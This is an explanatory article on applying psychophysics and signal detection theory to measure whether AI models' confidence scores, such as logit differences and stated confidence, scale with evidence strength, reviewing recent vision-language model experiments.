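# Using psychophysics to test whether AI confidence tracks the strength of evidence

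## Psychometric functions, signal detection theory and confidence ratings

Psychophysics is the branch of experimental psychology that measures how an observer's responses change as a stimulus changes in known steps. An experimenter makes a tone louder, or a cloud of drifting dots more orderly, and records the observer's answer and confidence at each step. Since 2025, researchers have run such experiments on language models (programs such as GPT-5 that produce text one fragment at a time) and on vision-language models, which also take images. The method is best suited to testing whether a model's confidence rises as it should when the evidence for an answer becomes twice as good.

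Evidence strength here means how far the available evidence favours one answer over another, and the experimenter sets it. Suppose a prompt lists ten draws from an urn, and the model must decide whether the urn holds mostly red or mostly blue balls. Eight red draws favour red more strongly than six do. Evidence weight, by contrast, is the amount or reliability of the evidence behind a belief, regardless of which answer it favours. A hundred draws that split evenly carry more weight than two that split evenly, though neither set favours a colour.

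The German physicist Gustav Fechner founded psychophysics in 1860 with a book that tried to relate the physical size of a stimulus to the size of the sensation. In 1884 the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce and his student Joseph Jastrow compared slightly different pressures on a fingertip and graded their confidence in each answer from 0 to 3. Another early experimenter, Henmon, found that confidence and accuracy go together on the whole, but that confidence is "not a reliable index of accuracy". Later research largely supports this, according to Fleming and Lau (2014) in *How to measure metacognition*. Psychologists learned the statistical model behind most of the measures below chiefly from David Green and John Swets's 1966 textbook, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*.

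### Calibration, discrimination and scaling

Confidence can be good or bad in three separate respects, and the usual scores cover only two of them.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy: answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Computer scientists usually summarise it with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy within each bin, and average the gaps, giving each bin b a weight according to its share of the N answers:

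ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Psychologists call the answer itself a type 1 judgment and the judgment of whether that answer is right a type 2 judgment, so the standard measure of discrimination is called the type 2 AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none.

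Scaling is the response of confidence to evidence strength, both its direction and its size.

A model can have zero calibration error even when its confidence does not vary with the strength of the evidence. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, getting 60% right on the 50 where the evidence is weak and all of them right on the 50 where it is strong. Its overall accuracy is 80%. If it reports 80% confidence on every question, its calibration error is zero, because all the answers fall in one bin, where confidence equals accuracy. Its type 2 AUROC is 0.5, because every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie.

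The table compares this model with three others that give the same 100 answers and differ only in their confidence. The fourth column shows the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better.

| Confidence reported | ECE | Type 2 AUROC | Brier score | Average confidence, weak to strong |
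|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% every time | 0 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 80% to 80% |
| 60% on weak items, 100% on strong | 0 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 60% to 100% |
| 50% on weak items, 55% on strong | 27.5 points | 0.81 | 0.23 | 50% to 55% |
| Weak items: 90% if right, 65% if wrong; strong items: 80% | 26 points | 1.00 | 0.11 | 80% to 80% |

The second model uses its evidence as well as one could ask. The third model's confidence rises with the strength of the evidence, but far too little. Type 2 AUROC cannot distinguish these two models because it depends only on the order of the ratings. The fourth model is contrived, though a system that checked its answers after giving them might behave a little like it. Its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and it has the best Brier score of the four, but its average confidence is no higher on strong evidence than on weak. No score computed from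 confidence and correctness alone could reveal this, because the calculation does not include evidence strength. Fleming and Lau note that all measures of discrimination reduce to operations on the joint distribution of confidence and accuracy.

Work on language models has mostly dealt with the contrast between calibration and discrimination. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, describes a model that reports 90% confidence on every question and is right on 90% of them. Its ECE is near-perfect, but its confidence is no help in deciding which answers to trust. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, describe the opposite case, a respondent who gives 100% to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one, so that discrimination is perfect and calibration is terrible. Real models fall in between. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition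 and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, show that GPT-3.5 has an AUROC of 0.778 on multiple-choice questions but is plainly overconfident. Testing whether confidence scales with the strength of evidence, however, requires varying the evidence deliberately, and psychophysics has a standard instrument for doing so.

### The psychometric function

A psychometric function is the curve that relates evidence strength to the probability of a given response. The horizontal axis carries the evidence strength x, and the vertical axis the proportion of correct answers, or of answers of one kind. The usual formula is

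ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) F(x; α, β)

F is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, often the cumulative normal distribution or the logistic curve. Wichmann and Hill (2001), in *The Psychometric Function II*, treat F as the part that describes the psychological mechanism of interest, while γ and λ set the curve's floor and ceiling and depend on other factors.

The threshold α is the position of the curve along the horizontal axis, usually the evidence strength at which F reaches one half, so an observer with a low threshold needs little evidence. β controls the slope, which is how fast responses change around the threshold. If the slope is steep, the observer goes from near-guessing to near-certainty over a small range of evidence strengths.

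The guess rate γ is the level of performance when the evidence is too weak to help. It is normally 0.5 with two options and 1/n with n options. *Fitting the psychometric function* uses the name "guess rate" for convenience but acknowledges that guessing does depend on the stimulus. The lapse rate λ is the error rate that remains however strong the evidence becomes. In people, researchers attribute these errors to inattention or faulty equipment. A model that returned an unreadable answer one time in fifty, regardless of the question, would also make errors however strong the evidence was. With γ = 0.5 and λ = 0.02, the proportion correct is 0.5 + 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.74 at threshold and cannot exceed 0.98 at any strength of evidence.

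Errors on the easiest items may only mean that the experimenter did not make them easy enough, so their rate should not be taken as λ. For this reason, *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* counts as lapses only the errors at the asymptote, the level at which the fitted curve flattens out. Fixing λ at zero also distorts the slope, because the whole curve must then flatten to fit a few stray errors made when the evidence is strong. This makes the observer look less responsive to evidence than it is.

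When the vertical axis shows choices and not accuracy, the horizontal axis can run through zero. In the urn task, x could be the number of red draws minus the number of blue, and the curve would show how often the model answers "red". The point of subjective equality is the value of x at which the two answers are equally likely. An even-handed observer has it at zero. If a model answers "red" half the time when there are four more blue draws than red, its point of subjective equality is −4 and it leans towards red. A study of human motion perception, *Introspective inference counteracts perceptual distortion*, uses a version of the formula that suits this kind of curve. It splits the lapses evenly between the two responses:

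P("red") = λ/2 + (1 − λ) Φ((x − μ)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Setting x = μ gives exactly one half, so μ is the point of subjective equality, and a larger σ means a shallower curve.

Psychometric curves can also describe decisions that don't depend on the senses. Zhang (2025), in *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves*, applies them to a lender who approves loans based on the borrower's chance of repaying and to a physician who prescribes based on the likelihood of disease. Zhang also shows that, under mild conditions, the curve is S-shaped for any decision maker who needs effort to tell neighbouring levels of evidence apart, even if their senses aren't noisy. Higher stakes make the curve steeper. An S-shaped curve from a language model would therefore be unsurprising, and the curve alone would not be enough to identify what produced it.

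### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory distinguishes the mistakes a model makes because it answers "red" too readily from those it makes because it cannot tell the urns apart.

Signal detection theory assumes that each trial produces a single quantity inside the observer, the internal evidence e. It comes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred at −d′/2 when the urn is mostly blue and at +d′/2 when it is mostly red. Sensitivity, d′ (read "d-prime"), is the distance between the two centres in standard deviation units. The observer answers "red" whenever e exceeds a fixed cut-off c, called the criterion, and "blue" otherwise.

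Neither quantity is visible from outside, but two observable rates determine both. The hit rate is the proportion of red urns that get the answer "red", and the false alarm rate is the proportion of blue urns that get it. On the model just described,

hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

false alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Let z stand for the inverse of Φ, the function that turns a proportion back into standard deviation units. Then z(hit rate) = d′/2 − c and z(false alarm rate) = −d′/2 − c. Subtract the second equation from the first and the criterion drops out; add them and the sensitivity drops out:

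d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −0.5 × (z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate))

A model with a hit rate of 0.84 and a false alarm rate of 0.16 has z values of 0.99 and −0.99, so its d′ is about 2.0 and its criterion, c, is 0. A second model with rates of 0.93 and 0.31 has z values of 1.48 and −0.50. Its d′ is also about 2.0, but its criterion is about −0.5. The two models are about equally good at telling the urns apart, but they have different policies about what to answer when unsure. The second needs less internal evidence to answer "red", so it correctly identifies more red urns but also raises more false alarms. With equal numbers of each urn, it gets 81% right and the first gets 84%, so accuracy alone would make it look slightly worse at telling the urns apart.

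Changing the prompt can shift a language model's criterion. Servajean and Servajean gave GPT-5 three two-choice tasks on sentences, such as deciding whether someone had deleted a "the", and sometimes warned in the prompt that one of the two answers carried a high risk. In all three tasks, the criterion c was below −0.6 when the warning concerned one answer and above 0.6 when it concerned the other. Sensitivity should not have changed, and in most comparisons across the models they tested it did not, but in the deleted-word task GPT-5's d′ differed by 41% between the prompt with no warning and one of the prompts with a warning. Ability and policy are separate in the mathematics, but they may be only roughly separate in an actual model.

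The theory also explains the shape of the psychometric function. If the internal evidence equals the stimulus value x plus normal noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and the observer answers "red" when the evidence exceeds a cut-off k, then the probability of "red" is Φ((x − k)/σ). The point of subjective equality is k, and the slope is steeper when σ is smaller.

Signal detection theory also helps determine how far confidence should rise. An unbiased observer in this setting is right with probability Φ(d′/2), which is 69% at d′ = 1, 84% at d′ = 2 and 98% at d′ = 4. Doubling sensitivity in this range should therefore raise average confidence by about 15 percentage points, and by less as accuracy nears 100%. This holds only for averages over many trials at one level. For single trials, researchers need another standard, and one candidate is statistical decision confidence, the probability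 that a choice is correct given the observer's noisy internal evidence.

### ROC curves and unequal variance

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate as the criterion varies and d′ stays fixed. The two models with hit/false alarm rates of 0.84/0.16 and 0.93/0.31 fall at different points on almost the same curve. The area under the curve is 0.5 for an observer who cannot discriminate and about 0.92 when d′ is 2.

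All of this assumes that the two distributions of internal evidence are equally wide, which can be tested by plotting z(hit rate) against z(false alarm rate). Moving the criterion changes z(hit rate) by the size of the move divided by the standard deviation for red urns, and z(false alarm rate) by the size of the move divided by the standard deviation for blue urns. The plot is therefore a straight line whose slope is the blue standard deviation divided by the red one. A slope of 1 means equal variance, while a slope of 0.7 would mean that red urns produce more variable evidence.

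Drawing the curve requires several criteria, and the best way to get them is to change the rewards or the mix of urns and run the experiment again. A popular shortcut is to use confidence ratings. Counting only "red, high confidence" as a "red" response imitates a cautious observer, and counting everything except "blue, high confidence" imitates a rash one. *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data* (Maniscalco and Lau, 2014) shows why this can mislead. In one simulation, the observer's two distributions had exactly the same width, but confidence was noisier after one response than after the other. An unequal-variance model fitted to these data returned a slope of 0.75. Similarly, data from a truly unequal-variance observer with a slope of 0.7 were almost indistinguishable from those of an equal-variance observer with lopsided confidence (0.72). Maniscalco's guide to the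 method therefore recommends assuming equal variance unless the experimenter has varied base rates or payoffs. The advice also applies to language models, since it is easy to rerun the test on them with a different mix of items.

### Scoring the confidence ratings

Rating confidence is a second detection task, in which the observer has to detect whether the answer just given is right. If confidence is either high or low, the type 2 hit rate is the proportion of correct answers that get high confidence, and the type 2 false alarm rate is the proportion of wrong answers that do. With more than two confidence levels, the line between high and low can be drawn in several places, each giving a pair of rates. These pairs trace the type 2 ROC curve, and the area under it is the type 2 AUROC.

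Researchers have tried putting the two type 2 rates into the formula for d′, but this fails because the evidence for right and wrong answers is not normally distributed. Each distribution is only the part of a normal distribution that falls on one side of the criterion. The result therefore changes with the observer's general readiness to be confident, which the measure was supposed to exclude. The area under the curve does not require normal distributions, and in theory a general tendency to give high or low ratings does not affect it.

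Another weakness of type 2 AUROC, which matters more when comparing models, is that it depends on how well the observer does the task. Maniscalco and Lau work through an observer with d′ = 2 and c = 0 who reports high confidence whenever the internal evidence lies more than one unit from the criterion. This observer has high confidence in 0.59 of correct answers and 0.14 of wrong ones, and these figures follow from the sensitivity and the cut-offs alone. An observer who answers at random is correct only by luck and cannot tell which answers are correct. For an ideal, unbiased observer, the type 2 AUROC is about 0.66 when d′ is 1 and about 0.80 when d′ is 2, although confidence makes the best possible use of the evidence in both cases. A model can therefore have a higher AUROC than another merely because the questions are easier for it.

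Maniscalco and Lau (2012), in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*, proposed a measure that takes this into account. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. One computes the ordinary d′ and c from the answers. Next one sets the answers aside and looks at the ratings only, split by response and by correctness. One then searches for the value of d′ that makes those ratings most probable for an observer who uses all of its evidence, while holding the ratio of criterion to sensitivity at its observed value. Both quantities are in the same units, so one can divide them:

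M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

Maniscalco and Lau later simulated ten million trials with d′ fixed at 2, adding normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the evidence behind the confidence rating but not to the evidence behind the answer. The fit gave a meta-d′ of 1.07, so the M-ratio was just over 0.5. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), explains that a ratio of 1 means confidence captures all the information the answer was based on. If some of that information is missing from the confidence rating, the ratio falls below 1. It can exceed 1 when confidence draws on information that did not drive the answer, as when an observer notices a mistake just after responding. In Maniscalco and Lau's original experiment, a visual task in which people chose between two intervals, participants' M-ratios were close to 1 but reliably below it.

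The correction can reverse a ranking. Servajean and Servajean had three models rate their confidence from 1 to 5 and found M-ratios between roughly 0.65 and 0.90. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had a higher type 2 AUROC but a lower M-ratio when judging whether sentences were positive or negative than Mistral-Medium-2508 had when judging whether sentences came from speech or writing. The sentiment task was easier, which raised DeepSeek's AUROC. The researchers varied both the model and the task to produce this example, and when they compared models on the same task, the two measures agreed. The type 2 AUROC is therefore most likely to mislead in comparisons across tasks or levels of difficulty.

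A low M-ratio can result from extra noise in the evidence used for confidence or from an observer applying the rating scale differently from one trial to the next, and Fleming and Lau point out that the measure cannot be used to distinguish these causes. Researchers have since questioned whether M-ratio is as independent of d′ and of overall confidence as originally hoped. M-ratio also assumes a task with two possible answers, and most questions put to a language model don't fit that format.

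Type 2 AUROC and meta-d′ also rest on the assumption that evidence strength stays roughly constant, so that any variation in accuracy and confidence comes from within the observer. This matters in experiments with graded evidence, because pooling strong and weak items changes what the two measures mean. The second model in the table had an AUROC of 0.81 overall, but it gave every answer on the weak items the same 60% confidence, and its AUROC on those items was 0.5. Its apparent ability to spot its own errors came entirely from being less confident on harder questions. A test of scaling is meant to detect exactly this pattern, but the pattern doesn't show that the model can tell right answers from wrong ones given the same evidence.

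Fleming and Lau mention two remedies. The first is to compute the measures separately at each level of evidence, which takes many more trials. The second is to fit separate psychometric functions to the high-confidence and low-confidence trials and compare their slopes. If confidence tracks accuracy, the high-confidence curve should be steeper. They warn that the difference in slopes may be affected by bias and may not account for differences in how well observers do the task. Computing the measures at each level is probably the better choice for language models, since a program can easily run ten thousand extra trials, far too many to ask of a volunteer.

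### How researchers obtain a model's confidence

A person in a psychophysics experiment reports confidence by pressing a button or moving a slider. Researchers can get a confidence value from a language model in three ways, which do not measure the same thing.

The most direct way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it. Stated confidence is the confidence expressed in a model's output, in words such as "I'm not sure" or numbers such as "70%". It is the only kind most users see, and researchers can collect it even when a company does not publish its model's internal scores.

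The second route uses the model's output probabilities instead of its reported confidence. Before a model produces each token (a word or a piece of one), it assigns a raw score, or logit, to every token it could produce, and a standard formula turns these scores into probabilities. On a two-choice question, the researcher can take the logit difference, which is the gap between the scores for the two candidate answers just before the model answers. If only those two tokens are considered, a difference D corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−D)) for the favoured answer, so a gap of 0 gives 50%, 2 gives 88%, and 4 gives 98%. For longer answers, Cacioli averages the logarithm of the probability over all the tokens of the answer. In another method, P(true), the researcher lets the model answer, then asks it in a separate query whether that answer is true and measures the probability of "true"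 against "false".

A continuous score let Cacioli apply the z-transformed slope to right and wrong answers instead of red and blue urns. On trivia questions, the slope ranged from 0.78 for Mistral-7B-Instruct to 1.18 for the base version of Llama-3-8B. Log-probabilities varied more among correct answers than wrong ones for Mistral, and the reverse was true for Llama. A single calibration figure would not show this difference. However, the score is the average probability of an answer's tokens, which Cacioli acknowledges partly reflects how fluent the wording is, so a right answer in an unusual phrasing can score poorly.

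The third way to measure confidence is to ask the model the same question repeatedly, with the usual randomness in how it picks tokens, and see how often its answers agree. If fourteen out of twenty answers agree, the confidence is 70%. Steyvers and Peters compare this to a theory of human confidence in which people feel sure when the candidate answers that come to mind agree with one another. If the model answers immediately with a single token, repetition merely estimates the token probability using more computation. The two measures differ when the model reasons at length before answering. The reasoning may have settled on an answer by the last step, so the final token has a probability near 1 in every run, even though different runs end in different answers.

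According to Steyvers and Peters, studies consistently find that token probabilities separate right from wrong answers better than stated confidence does. So when a model's stated confidence stays flat as the evidence improves, the model may have failed to detect the improvement, or it may have detected it without reporting it. Only measuring the output scores on the same trials can show which happened.

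## The case that a model's answer scores are a graded readout of evidence

The best evidence that a language model's confidence can follow the strength of the evidence comes from its output scores. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) ran a classic psychophysics experiment on four vision-language models. They varied how strongly an image favoured one of two answers and recorded the difference between the model's logits for the two answers on each trial.

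Earlier researchers had found that such scores predict correctness, but a score can do that without measuring the evidence. Suppose a model scores its answers higher whenever a question mentions a famous person, and questions about famous people happen to be easier. The score will predict correctness fairly well without reflecting the evidence for the particular answer. Kumaran and colleagues argue that, at least in simple decisions, the logit difference rises and falls with the noisy internal evidence that decides the model's answer. Someone who knew that evidence and how the images give rise to it could calculate the probability that the answer is right. The score would then contain all the information needed for a good confidence judgment, whether or not the model turns it into a percentage.

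### The ideal observer and its four signatures

The standard of comparison is statistical decision confidence, which rests on a simple model of the observer. The experimenter sets the evidence strength Δ, which is positive when the stimulus favours answer A and negative when it favours B. The observer has access only to

d = Δ + ε

where ε is random noise with a mean of zero. The observer answers A if d is positive and B if d is negative. The size of d, ignoring its sign, determines the confidence, because noise is unlikely to have carried d a long way past zero on the wrong side. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and all evidence strengths over a wide range are equally common, the probability of being right is Φ(|d|).

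A vision-language model computes the same scores whenever it receives the same image, so it has no noise of this kind. The researchers made many images with the same Δ but different irrelevant details, and used the differences between images as ε.

Nobody can observe d directly, in a person or in a model. If the logit difference always moves in the same direction as d, however, it should have four properties, which Kumaran and colleagues list from the least to the most demanding:

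1. Psychometric function: the model chooses A more often as the evidence increasingly favours A.
2. Signed evidence: the logit difference itself climbs from negative to positive as the evidence moves from favouring B to favouring A.
3. Prediction at fixed strength: among stimuli of equal strength, answers with a larger logit difference are more often right.
4. Folded-X: as the evidence gets stronger, the logit difference grows on correct trials and shrinks on errors.

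An orderly psychometric function and a well-behaved signed score show only that the evidence affects the score, and a crude rule of thumb could produce both. Predicting accuracy among items of equal evidence strength is a harder test, because it rules out confidence that tracks only difficulty, as in the model whose confidence was 60% on every weak item and 100% on every strong one.

### Why confidence should fall on errors

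An observer is less sure of a mistake when the evidence against it is stronger, because only more extreme noise can then cause the mistake. If Δ is 2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the observer errs only when ε falls below −2. Noise that extreme is rare, and noise much more extreme is far rarer, so on most of these errors d is only just below zero. If Δ is 0, d can easily land well to either side of zero.

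The exact averages follow from the formula for the mean of a normal distribution with one side cut off. Let φ be the height of the standard normal curve. For Δ of zero or more,

mean size of d on correct trials = Δ + φ(Δ)/Φ(Δ)

mean size of d on errors = φ(Δ)/Φ(−Δ) − Δ

| Evidence strength Δ | Proportion correct | Mean size of d, correct trials | Mean size of d, errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
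| 1 | 84% | 1.29 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 98% | 2.06 | 0.37 |

The two columns start from the same value and move apart. On a graph where Δ runs from negative to positive, the lines for correct trials and errors form an X that crosses at zero. Folding the graph at zero lays one half of the X on the other. Averaging over all trials would hide the pattern. The overall mean rises from 0.80 to 1.17 to 2.02, because errors on strong evidence are too few to pull it down.

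The folded-X pattern does not require normally distributed noise. In *A mathematical framework for statistical decision confidence* (2016), Hangya, Sanders and Kepecs proved that it follows from two assumptions. First, the observer must convert internal evidence into confidence by the same rule at every evidence strength. Second, as the evidence gets stronger, a steadily larger share of errors must come from internal states that give low confidence. The three researchers also simulated t-tests on samples from two populations and got a folded-X when they used one minus the p-value as confidence, although a t-test does not calculate the probability of being right. So a folded-X shows that a signal reflects sensible use of noisy evidence, but not that it was computed with Bayes' rule.

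The urn task is a poor place to look for the pattern because the stimulus doesn't fully determine the right answer, unlike in the contrast, size and shape tasks described below. An urn of mostly red balls will occasionally yield eight blue draws out of ten. An observer who sees those draws should answer "blue" with high confidence, but will be wrong. Errors like this need not become less confident as the evidence gets stronger.

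### Rats, people and the same test

Psychologists and neuroscientists developed the test partly because animals cannot report a percentage. Hangya and colleagues describe how researchers in 2008 identified confidence-related signals in the rat orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region involved in predicting outcomes, by looking for patterns common to models of confidence. The rats were sorting odours, and how long they would wait for a reward also depended on how easy the odour was to sort and whether they had sorted it correctly, as the folded-X requires.

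People can report their confidence directly. In *Signatures of a statistical computation in the human sense of confidence*, Sanders, Hangya and Kepecs played two streams of clicks, one to each ear, to five volunteers over 22,427 trials. The volunteers said which stream was faster, then rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The rates ranged from 50 clicks a second in both ears to 65 in one and 35 in the other. As the difference in rates grew, confidence rose when people were right and fell when they were wrong, and this held for each of the five. The researchers then estimated each person's noise from the choices alone and used it to predict the confidence ratings. The predictions followed the data closely, with no further adjustment except to match how often each person used each rating.

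Sanders and colleagues found the same patterns when 27 other people judged which of two countries had the larger population. Here the evidence came from memory, and the volunteers had no training or feedback.

The human studies include one prediction that is missing from the list for language models. When the evidence favours neither answer, average confidence should be 75%, even though accuracy is 50%, because noise alone pushes d some way from zero and the observer can't tell noise from evidence. With Δ = 0, Φ(|d|) is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5 and 1, which gives an average of 0.75. This looks like overconfidence, but the observer is perfectly calibrated over the experiment as a whole. The figure is exact only when evidence strengths are spread evenly over a wide range. Kumaran and colleagues concentrated their images near the point where the two answers are hardest to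 tell apart, so the 75% figure would not have been a fair test for their data.

### Contrast, size and shape

Kumaran and colleagues built three tasks out of simple pictures. In the contrast task, the model compares two side-by-side patches of visual noise and picks the one with higher contrast. Δ is the difference in contrast, and every image uses fresh noise. In the size task, one dark circle appears above another and the model picks the larger one. The circles shift randomly by up to six pixels. In the shape task, the model labels a single figure, somewhere between a square and a circle, as "angular" or "round". There is no objective point where "round" begins, so the researchers first located each model's own boundary and measured Δ from there. The shape task is a weaker test than the other two because an error in it is a departure from how the model usually answers.

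Three of the four models were small enough for the researchers to run themselves: Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL 7B and Google's Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 12B. These answered immediately with a single letter or word. The fourth, Google's Gemini Flash 3, writes out its reasoning before it answers.

Qwen produced orderly psychometric curves in all three tasks, and its average logit difference rose nearly linearly with the evidence. In the size task, however, it favored the upper circle. The lower circle's radius had to be about 6% larger than the upper one's before Qwen answered "below" half the time. When the circles were equal, the fitted curve predicted "below" answers about 12.5% of the time.

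Kumaran and colleagues sorted the trials into four bands of evidence strength and found that the logit difference still predicted which answers were right within each band. For each unit of the confidence measure, the odds of a right answer rose by a factor of 4.3 in the size task, 7.2 in the shape task, and more in the contrast task. The bands are coarse, but differences in strength within them cannot account for much of this result. In the contrast task, the exact evidence strength predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.864, the logit difference with 0.907, and the two together with 0.926. The score therefore carries information about the particular image beyond how difficult the experimenter had made it.

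The folded-X also appeared. On the contrast task, Qwen's logit difference rose by 8.08 per unit of evidence strength when it was right and fell by 1.11 when it was wrong. The table also lists slopes for the other models, but only the signs are comparable across rows because the slopes' units differ between tasks and the logit scales differ between models.

| Model and task | Slope on correct trials | Slope on errors |
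|---|---|---|
| Qwen, contrast | +8.08 | −1.11 |
| Qwen, size | +7.21 | −3.70 |
| Gemma 3, contrast | +48.7 | flat |
| Gemma 3, shape | +58.8 | −34.6 |
| Gemma 4, contrast | +58.5 | −12.8 |
| Gemma 4, shape | +150.9 | −34.6 |
| Gemini Flash 3, contrast | +13.8 | −19.1 |

Qwen on shape and Gemma 3 on size also showed the pattern, which makes eight cases out of nine. The researchers left out Gemma 4's size task because the model chose one answer so often that it got only 50.9% right.

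The exception is Gemma 3 on contrast. Kumaran and colleagues treat its flat error line as neutral, since it neither falls, as the theory predicts, nor rises, as it might if the theory were wrong. That is generous, because the experimenters controlled the evidence most tightly in the contrast task, and Gemma 3 got nearly one answer in ten wrong over tens of thousands of trials, so there were plenty of errors to measure. It is better to count the result as a failed prediction, though a mild one, because the same model's logit difference did predict correctness at fixed evidence strength on the same task.

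Gemma 4 passed the test, but that does not make its score a good guide to its errors. On the shape task, evidence strength alone predicted correctness much better than the logit difference did (AUROC 0.908 against 0.815), and combining the two raised the AUROC only to 0.922.

Gemini required a different readout because its written reasoning usually settles the answer, and drives the score to its limit, before the final token. The researchers cut the reasoning off at 90% of its length and asked for an answer based on the reasoning so far. Accuracy at that point did not differ significantly from accuracy after the full reasoning, and the logit difference was still graded. The folded-X was clear, and the data included 1,811 errors. But this readout describes Gemini's state shortly before it would have finished. When a user lets the model finish, the final score may no longer vary, even though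 the earlier score was graded.

### City populations

The researchers next asked Qwen which of two cities has more people, a task much like the human one with countries. They drew 50,000 pairs from a database of large cities and used the logarithm of the population ratio as Δ. Qwen must now recall and compare facts, and the researchers have much less control over the evidence, because it may have learned a great deal about one city and almost nothing about another of the same size.

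Qwen got 61.8% right and leaned heavily towards option A. According to the fitted curve, it chose correctly about 83% of the time when A was twice as populous as B, and about 55% of the time when B was twice as populous as A. The logit difference still predicted correctness among pairs with similar population ratios. The score also showed the folded-X pattern, rising by 0.30 for each doubling of the population ratio on correct trials and falling by 0.15 on errors. Gemma 3, which saw every pair in both orders, got 60.5% right and had corresponding slopes of +0.68 and −0.59. The researchers also checked whether differences in population ratio within the bands explained Gemma 3's result at fixed strength, but adding the exact ratio to the analysis barely changed the effect.

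Kumaran and colleagues regard this as the clearest separation between the experimenter's evidence and the model's own. The population ratio only weakly predicts which city Qwen will choose, but the score behaves as if it measured whatever evidence Qwen did have. This supports the theory, because the folded-X depends on variation at fixed strength and the city task has plenty of it.

The effect is small, however. Across all pairs, the logit difference separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59 for both models, and a pattern this faint would be hard to see with fewer than tens of thousands of trials. Qwen's logit difference also depends a good deal on which city is listed as option A, which has nothing to do with population. Kumaran and colleagues contrast a readout of the evidence with a heuristic score, which may include irrelevant information of this kind. An ideal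 observer would subtract the preference for option A before judging how sure to be. The four signatures can appear despite a constant preference like this one, so finding them does not show that the score excludes irrelevant information.

### Blurred scenes and the missing fall

The pattern did not hold in the last set of experiments, which used CLEVR, a collection of computer-drawn scenes of coloured blocks, balls and cylinders, with questions about them. The researchers blurred the images by varying amounts and asked Qwen and Gemini whether two groups of objects were equal in number, or whether an object of a certain description was present.

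Blur makes a question harder without favouring either answer, so it provides no signed scale on which to plot a psychometric function. The researchers could still test whether the logit difference predicts correctness at a fixed level of blur, and it did. Adding the logit difference to the amount of blur raised the AUROC for predicting correctness by 0.029 to 0.072. The improvement remained when they also controlled for the number of objects, their variety and how crowded the scene was.

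This result is less secure for Qwen, which answered "yes" so often that the researchers kept only the questions whose right answer was "yes" or "equal". As a result, every right answer in the remaining data is a yes and every wrong answer is a no. A constant lean towards yes, combined with fluctuations unrelated to the picture, would be enough to make large logit differences go with right answers. Gemini had no such lean and its data include both kinds of question, so its improvements of 0.072 for counting and 0.029 for the presence of an object are more reliable.

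On correct trials, the logit difference grew as the image became sharper in all four combinations of model and question. On errors, none of the four showed the clear fall that the theory predicts for simple decisions. The error slopes were +0.06 for Qwen and −0.09 for Gemini on counting, and +0.02 for Qwen and +0.14 for Gemini on whether an object was present. Kumaran and colleagues write that the error slope was never negative. Gemini's slope on counting was negative, but it was tiny compared with the +1.18 on Gemini's correct trials.

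Kumaran and colleagues argue that this is not evidence against the theory, because the theory predicts a folded-X only for a process in which the experimenter knows what the evidence is and how it reaches the decision. Nobody knows how blur affects the evidence a model uses to count blocks, so the theory makes no prediction that could fail. They illustrate this with an imagined memory test in which a model has to say which of two items appeared more often during the experiment, but cannot separate familiarity gained there from familiarity it already had. Its confidence might be sensible given its total familiarity and still look wrong to an experimenter who measures only the part gained in the experiment. They also allow that the model might ignore relevant information or combine it badly, and they say that the CLEVR data are not enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

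The argument is sound within limits, but it protects the theory more than it should. They also describe the population ratio as only a noisy stand-in for the evidence Qwen uses, yet they count the folded-X found with that ratio as support. If a pattern found under a poorly understood process is evidence for the theory, its absence under another poorly understood process should be some evidence against the theory.

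A more specific, testable explanation is that the observer can tell how good the view is. Rausch and Zehetleitner (2019) considered such an observer in *The folded X-pattern is not necessarily a statistical signature of decision confidence*. A driver in heavy rain, for example, knows that the view is poor, whatever colour the traffic light appears to be. This observer breaks the assumption that confidence follows the same rule at every evidence strength, and is right to, because the same internal evidence deserves more trust in clear conditions.

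Suppose the observer knows that the evidence strength is either +Δ or −Δ, with equal probability. Comparing the two normal curves gives odds of e raised to the power 2Δ|d| in favour of the chosen answer, so confidence on a logit scale should be 2Δ|d|. On errors, |d| averaged 0.80, 0.53 and 0.37 for Δ of 0, 1 and 2, which makes average confidence 0, about 1.1 and about 1.5. Confidence on errors now rises with evidence strength, although the observer uses the evidence perfectly. In Rausch and Zehetleitner's simulations, as the observer's knowledge of the viewing conditions got worse, the slope of confidence on errors went from positive to flat to negative.

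This fits the results for language models fairly well. In the contrast, size and population tasks, the model compares two quantities, and the difficulty lies in the comparison itself. Blur is a visible property of the whole picture, so a vision-language model could register it separately from the answer. Human experiments show a similar split. Rausch and Zehetleitner found that people show the folded-X when they compare click rates or populations. But in two experiments with moving dots and one with briefly visible patterns, people's confidence in their errors rose with the strength of the stimulus. In all three, the quality of the stimulus was separate from the feature people had to judge.

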